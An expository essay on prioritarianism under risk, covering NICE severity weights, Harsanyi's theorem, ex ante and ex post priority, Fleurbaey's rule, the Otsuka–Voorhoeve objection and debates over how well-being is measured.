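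In *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) recalculated the severity weights for 39 past decisions using the new EQ-5D-5L values. Only one weight changed, from 1.7 to 1.2, and the mean fell from 1.133 to 1.121. The absolute shortfall fell by as much as 3.8 QALYs in one case, but the proportional shortfall, which determines most weights, changed less.

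NICE has no immediate plans to change the weights or cut-offs, though it has said it would investigate if the mean weight since 2022 stayed below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. A larger study of public preferences began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). NICE wants the study to examine whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match what people value, and how the size and type of the loss and the gain affect their answers. NICE has also called for research on which social groups lose care when the NHS pays for new treatments. The preference study could improve the weights for patients who gain, but NICE would need the research on lost care to decide how to weight those who lose.

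## Two objections from risk and from the scale of well-being

Planners must choose treatments before they know how each patient will fare. NICE judges severity by a group's average loss, so a drug that prevents severe illness in a few members of the group may get no extra weight. Prioritarians face a similar choice: they must decide whether to apply their concave function to people's expected well-being or to the well-being they end up with. Both options have serious drawbacks, and a theorem from 1955 explains why utilitarians avoid them.

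### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Mongin (1994) states it, the theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory. This means that we can give every outcome a number, uᵢ, so that person i ranks gambles by the average of uᵢ over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
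- Society's ranking of gambles obeys the same theory, with a number W for each outcome.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

It follows that

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where b and the weights a₁ to aₙ are constants. If society also treats people alike and measures their utilities on a common scale, the weights are equal and W ranks outcomes by the plain sum.

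By the third premise, the social value of a gamble depends only on each person's expected utility, so it is some function F of those n numbers. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, in which people's utilities are the lists x and y, each person's expected utility is the average of their two levels, and the gamble is worth F(½x + ½y). By the second premise, it is also worth ½F(x) + ½F(y). These two expressions must be equal for every x and y, and the same goes for every other probability, so F cannot curve. If F were a sum of strictly concave functions, the first expression would be larger than the second whenever x and y differed.

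The theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the numbers that represent people's rankings of gambles. A further premise, which Adler and Holtug call Bernoulli in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects these numbers with well-being. Under Bernoulli, one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. If Bernoulli is true, each uᵢ can be the person's well-being, and the theorem rules out a priority function.

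### Priority after the risk or before it

Suppose everyone can have either a well-being of 66 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of 100 and 36. The gamble has an expected value of 68, so by Bernoulli it is better for every person. A prioritarian who applies the square root to final outcomes scores the gamble at ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 and the certain option at √66, or 8.12, so they choose the certain option. Philosophers call this rule ex post prioritarianism because it applies the weights after the risk is resolved. Adler and Norheim describe it as a natural way to extend the theory to government policy.

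The planner in this example would turn down the gamble for any certain level above 64, even if a single coin toss determined everyone's level and left them all equally well off. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers this hard to justify. Concern about unequal outcomes cannot explain the planner's caution, because everyone will have the same outcome.

Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, shows that prioritarians who follow the rule must sometimes recommend acts that increase inequality, lower total well-being and make everyone's prospects worse. For example, suppose a coin toss will leave two people both at 4 or both at 100. A planner can arrange for one of them, picked at random, to rise from 4 to 9 in the bad case but fall from 100 to 90 in the good one. This creates inequality and lowers each person's expected well-being from 52 to 50.75.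 Yet the expected sum of the square roots of their well-being rises from 12 to 12.24, because the gain comes when people are badly off.

Ex ante prioritarians avoid these results by applying the function to each person's expected well-being. They score the first gamble at √68, or 8.25, and accept it. But their view has a problem when one person's good luck is another's bad luck. In Adler and Holtug's example, a coin toss decides whether Carlie gets 80 and Dave 20, or the reverse. The alternative is 50 for each. Since both people expect 50 either way, an ex ante prioritarian is indifferent, despite thinking either outcome of the toss worse than 50 each. If the winner got 82 instead of 80, the ex ante prioritarian would prefer the coin toss while knowing that its outcome would be worse.

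Fleurbaey gives a more realistic version. Suppose that climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm people in the tropics, or do the opposite, and that either result would be much worse than no climate change. If nobody yet knows which group will lose, everyone's expected well-being might be the same as without climate change. An ex ante prioritarian would then have to call climate change harmless, despite knowing that the result will be worse either way.

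Carlie and Dave also show that prioritarians cannot avoid the conflict simply by rejecting expected utility theory for society, because the conflict follows from only two assumptions about gambles. The first, which decision theorists call state dominance, is that a gamble is better if its outcome is better whatever happens. The second is that a gamble is better if it is better for everyone. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets 80 and which gets 20. With the square root, levels of 80 and 20 are as good as 45 each, so giving both people 46 for certain is better however the coin lands. But it is worse for both of them in expectation, because the coin flip gives each an expected level of 50.

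Adler and Holtug point out that every ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle faces this conflict, including egalitarian ones. Utilitarians avoid it because they are indifferent between a split of 80 and 20 and a split of 50 each. Someone who finds that indifference unacceptable can accept the conflict as a consequence of caring about distribution at all. This is a fair reply to the charge that prioritarians have made a special mistake, but it leaves open which assumption they should give up.

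### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise, that society's ranking obeys expected utility theory. In Fleurbaey's version of the example, a planner can give a prize to Ann, who would then have 4 while Bob has 0, or toss a coin for it. Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians are indifferent, because either way one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0. Diamond thought that tossing the coin was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either, so a society that is indifferent between Ann's winning and Bob's winning violates the theory if it prefers the coin toss.

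An ex ante prioritarian can explain Diamond's preference. With the coin, each person expects 2 and the score is √2 + √2, or 2.83. Without it, the score is √4 + √0, or 2. But if Ann wins the toss, she then expects 4 and Bob expects 0, so by the same calculation it is better to toss again, and so on for ever. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that planners should calculate expectations from a fixed time, such as just before the first toss. There is then no reason to toss again, because Bob has already had his chance.

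The philosopher John Broome gave a different answer, which keeps Harsanyi's premise. If it matters that Bob had a fair chance, losing a fair lottery is a different outcome for him from being passed over, and his well-being number should reflect this. If losing the toss leaves him at 1 instead of 0, the coin toss has a higher expected total, and even a utilitarian prefers it. Fleurbaey adopts this answer and assumes that the well-being numbers already include everything relevant about how an outcome came about. This answers Diamond's objection, but it makes well-being harder to measure, because two people with the same health, income and happiness could now have different levels of well-being.

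### Fleurbaey's rule

Fleurbaey wanted a rule that avoids the faults of all three approaches, and required it to meet three conditions. First, a gamble that is certain to turn out better than another must not rank below it. Second, if everyone is sure to end up equally well off, the planner should rank gambles by the expected well-being that they all share. Third, when there is no risk, an outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher.

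These conditions lead to ranking gambles by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. We can replace each possible outcome with one in which everyone has that outcome's equally distributed equivalent. Each new outcome is as good as the one it replaces, so by the first condition the new gamble is as good as the original. Everyone now faces the same risk and will end up equally well off, so by the second condition the planner should compare expected values.

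The table applies the rules to two people who each have either 66 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 36. The figures are averages per person, and the priority function is the square root.

| Option | Utilitarian | Ex post priority | Ex ante priority | Fleurbaey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 66 | 66 | 8.12 | 8.12 | 66 |
| One coin, both get 100 or both get 36 | 68 | 8 | 8.25 | 68 |
| A separate coin for each person | 68 | 8 | 8.25 | 66 |
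| One coin, one gets 100 and the other 36 | 68 | 8 | 8.25 | 64 |

Only Fleurbaey's rule distinguishes between the three gambles. It ranks the gamble above the certain option when the two people win or lose together, and below it when one person's win is the other's loss. With separate coins, the two considerations happen to cancel out.

Some people would object that shared luck is the worst kind, because bad luck is then a catastrophe for everyone. Fleurbaey suspects that people have this intuition because they fear for later generations, whose existence a catastrophe might threaten. Since the rule already counts everyone, including later generations, he thinks there is no further reason to avoid sharing the risk.

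A bigger disadvantage is that the rule violates separability. Suppose that only one of the two people faces the choice between 66 and the gamble, and nothing can affect the other. If the other person is at 36, the gamble scores higher under the rule, by 50 to 49.9. If the other person is at 100, the certain 66 scores higher, by 82.1 to 82. The other person might have died centuries ago, so Parfit's complaint about Egyptology applies. In the second case, the planner also chooses the option with lower expected well-being for the only person with anything at stake.

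According to *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), such a rule can ignore the dead only if it is utilitarian or takes a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of aversion to inequality, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

### One person's risk

Prioritarians could still defend the ex post rule by pointing out that when luck is not shared, some people end up worse off than others. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, made that defence harder with a case that involves only one person. In Adler and Holtug's version, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

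| | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

If Anandi were choosing for herself, she could sensibly choose the second treatment, which gives her more expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian has to say that it would be better to give her the first.

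Suppose instead that Bernard is certain to develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and we can treat only one of them. Treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The prioritarian treats Bernard, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree, but they object that the prioritarian reasons in the same way in both cases. If the second treatment turns out badly for Anandi, we can tell her that it was the better bet for her. We cannot tell Bernard anything similar if we treat Chimwala, because he never had a chance of receiving Chimwala's benefit. On their view, prioritarians wrongly treat one person's possible futures as if they belonged to different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also fault utilitarians for treating two people as if they were one.

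Philosophers disagree about how damaging the one-person objection is. Agmon and Hitchens note that David McCarthy considers it enough to reject prioritarianism, while Dennis McKerlie and Wlodek Rabinowicz do not. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that equality matters, whereas McCarthy favours utilitarianism, which, like prioritarianism, treats the two cases alike.

### Replies on behalf of priority

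Rabinowicz pointed out the conflict before Otsuka and Voorhoeve used it as an objection. In *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002), he accepts Bernoulli and rejects the principle that a gamble is better if it is better for everyone, though he keeps the corresponding principle for outcomes. He argues that priority weights apply to moral evaluation, not to a person's evaluation of their own prospects. The second treatment can therefore be better for Anandi and still be morally worse.

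Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, agrees and tries to make the result less surprising. When a patient is unconscious and cannot state a preference, many people think the doctors should not take every risk that the patient could reasonably take. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, the doctors should respect that choice, and the patient does nothing wrong by making it. Anandi's freedom to gamble is therefore compatible with prioritarianism, provided that prioritarians also value people's autonomy.

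Parfit also argues that a better bet is not always a good enough justification. Suppose that either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse, and we don't know which. We can raise whoever is worse off to 20 or whoever is better off to 91. Helping the better-off person gives each man an expected well-being of 50.5 instead of 50. Otsuka agrees that we should still help the worse-off person. Yet Tom's chances are the same as they would be without Ted. Parfit infers that if we can't answer Tom's complaint by saying "it was the better bet for you" in the case with Ted, we can't do so when Tom is alone.

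The inference is open to doubt, because when Ted is involved, our choice is certain to favour one person over another who is worse off, and it isn't obvious that Tom's complaint depends only on his own chances. Still, Parfit's example shows that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cannot rely on expected well-being alone and need to explain why its weight depends on who else is affected.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's second, more modest claim is that even if we should give some priority to a person's worse possible future, we should give more when the loss and the gain would go to different people. Parfit accommodates this by giving weight to people's prospects as well as to outcomes. Suppose a safe treatment would let a patient live to 70, while a risky one offers an even chance of living to 60 or 90, which raises the patient's life expectancy to 75. Now suppose two patients would both live to 70 with the safe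 treatment. With the risky one, there is an even chance that the first lives to 60 and the second to 70, or that the first lives to 70 and the second to 90. The first patient's life expectancy falls to 65 and the second's rises to 80. A planner who also gives priority to people with poor prospects has an additional reason to avoid the risk in the two-patient case.

This combined view also lets Parfit recommend a coin toss when two patients have equal claims to a single cure. But it requires two sets of weights instead of one, and it still gives some priority to Anandi's worse future, which is what Otsuka and Voorhoeve objected to.

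Other prioritarians would use the priority function only to settle conflicts between people, and follow expected well-being when only one person is affected. They can then give Anandi the second treatment and still help Bernard before Chimwala. But if the second treatment would also slightly reduce a neighbour's well-being, there is a conflict between two people, so the square root applies and Anandi gets the first treatment. It is hard to believe that such a trivial loss to a neighbour should change which treatment Anandi gets.

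Nils Holtug offers two further replies. The first is that it is natural to care more about a benefit to a child in a future where the child is badly off than about an equal benefit in a future where the child flourishes. The second is that the value of a choice depends on what actually happens, so the right treatment for Anandi is the one for the impairment she will develop. On this view, what is good for her is also what is morally best, but her doctors don't know which impairment she will develop.

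### What makes one benefit larger than another

All these examples assume that we know how large each benefit is. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, argues that nobody can assess prioritarianism without asking what utility numbers measure. He adapts Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb to a family with one child, who has an even chance of remaining healthy or becoming severely disabled. Moving to the suburb would benefit a healthy child slightly more than moving to the city would benefit a disabled one. An aunt makes the decision, because parents may have a special duty to serve their child's interests.

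Otsuka measures the size of a benefit by the preferences that an ideally rational and self-interested person would have between gambles. Saying that the suburb offers the larger expected benefit therefore means that it would be rational for the child to prefer it. If the aunt chooses the city, she gives her nephew something other than what he has most reason to want for himself, and no other child gains from it. Parfit held that a patient in a similar position could rationally choose the more cautious treatment even though it offered less expected well-being. On Otsuka's measure this is impossible, because if it were rational to prefer the cautious treatment, that treatment would offer more expected well-being.

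Broome's objection goes further. Suppose that for Leila, a well-being level of 64 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of 36 or 100. If choices under risk measure well-being, the rise from 36 to 64 must be as large as the rise from 64 to 100, so these numbers are wrong. Their square roots, 6, 8 and 10, are equally spaced. If the same correction applies to everyone, a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the original numbers and a utilitarian who adds up the corrected ones will agree about every outcome. They disagree about whether the square root is a moral weight or a correction to the scale.

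According to the philosopher Jacob Nebel, Broome also thinks that we can use Harsanyi's theorem itself to compare different people's well-being. On Nebel's account, when we judge how much one person's benefit counts against another's, we also settle how large the benefits are. The size of a benefit then cannot differ from its moral importance, so a priority function has no role. Parfit replied that this would undermine egalitarianism too. Egalitarians and prioritarians could no longer disagree with utilitarians about whether a smaller benefit to a worse-off person can do more good, only about which benefit was smaller. He believed that the objection could be answered, but did not try to answer it.

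A prioritarian might accept utilities based on risk and apply g to them. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this view technical prioritarianism and distinguishes it from primitivist prioritarianism, which treats amounts of well-being as basic. She argues that the two are entirely different theories, and that the intuition that the worse off should have priority does not support the technical one.

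Leila's case suggests why. The numbers 6, 8 and 10 already reflect the caution about risk that is reasonable for her. If a planner takes square roots again, they become 2.45, 2.83 and 3.16, and 8 for certain now ranks above a gamble that is equally good for her. The second curve makes the planner more cautious on her behalf than her own interests require. Believing that badly off people matter more does not by itself justify this extra caution. The planner may also be counting the same curve twice, as can happen in surveys that ask people to weigh well-being.

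### An independent measure and what it commits prioritarians to

Adler and Holtug answered Broome's objection in 2025 by arguing that we should first find a measure of well-being that is plausible in its own right, and only then ask how to rank outcomes. The square roots of Leila's original numbers fail this test if the only reason to call them her well-being is that they turn a prioritarian ranking into a utilitarian one. Once an independent measure fixes the size of each benefit, the plain sum and the sum with g rank some outcomes differently, so the disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians is real.

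This answer commits prioritarians to the view that differences in well-being are facts we can know without looking at choices between gambles, and can compare between people. They also need a measure fine enough to show that a rise from 36 to 64 is smaller than a rise from 64 to 100. Fleurbaey and Zuber discuss two candidates. One, which goes back to Edgeworth, counts the smallest differences a person can notice and treats each as equally valuable. The other uses answers to questions about happiness or life satisfaction. Both rely on comparing what different people perceive, which remains controversial. A utilitarian who wants to add up well-being on a scale independent of risk needs such a measure too.

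Prioritarians who have an independent measure of well-being must also decide whether Bernoulli's hypothesis holds for that measure. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's theorem is about a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that calling these utilities well-being requires a separate argument. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that several more recent papers defend equating these utilities with well-being. If Sen and Weymark are right, people could reasonably be cautious with their own well-being, giving more weight to a chance of losing 10 units than to an equal chance of gaining 10.

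Suppose, for instance, that the value of a gamble for a person is the expected square root of their well-being. The certain 66 is then better for everyone than the gamble between 100 and 36, so the ex post prioritarian who chooses it respects everyone's interests and satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. The utilitarian who adds up well-being on the independent scale chooses the gamble and makes everyone's prospects worse. On this assumption, Anandi should have the treatment for the severe impairment because it gives her the better prospect.

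The same assumption changes Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, in which an impartial judge imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the judge ranks societies by average well-being, but a judge who takes the square root of each person's well-being before averaging ranks them as a prioritarian does. The philosopher Lara Buchak's judge is cautious in a different way, giving extra weight to the worst possibilities, so the weight on each person's well-being depends on their rank. Parfit rejected the whole method because asking what would be rational for self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance leaves out any moral reason to favour the worse off.

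Rejecting Bernoulli removes the conflict only if g has exactly the same curve as people's reasonable caution about risk. If the two curves differ, planners will again sometimes choose what is worse for everyone in prospect. The value of γ would therefore no longer be a moral choice, since it would follow from how careful it makes sense to be with one's own life. Everyone would also need to have the same degree of caution. If the right curve were the square root for Leila but the logarithm for somebody else, Harsanyi's theorem would require a planner to add the square root of her well-being to the logarithm of the other person's, and no common priority function could do that. Since people's actual attitudes to risk vary widely, a prioritarian would have to say that many of them are mistaken about what is good for them.

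In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defines the priority view by how it ranks gambles, without assuming any scale of well-being or the axioms of expected utility theory. He then recovers the usual formulas by adding further assumptions. He defends the central idea behind giving priority to the worse off, but still concludes that the view fails.

Prioritarians who want γ to express a moral judgement, as Parfit did, have reason to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and an independent scale of well-being. They must then accept that choosing 66 for everyone can be right even when the gamble would give each person a better prospect.
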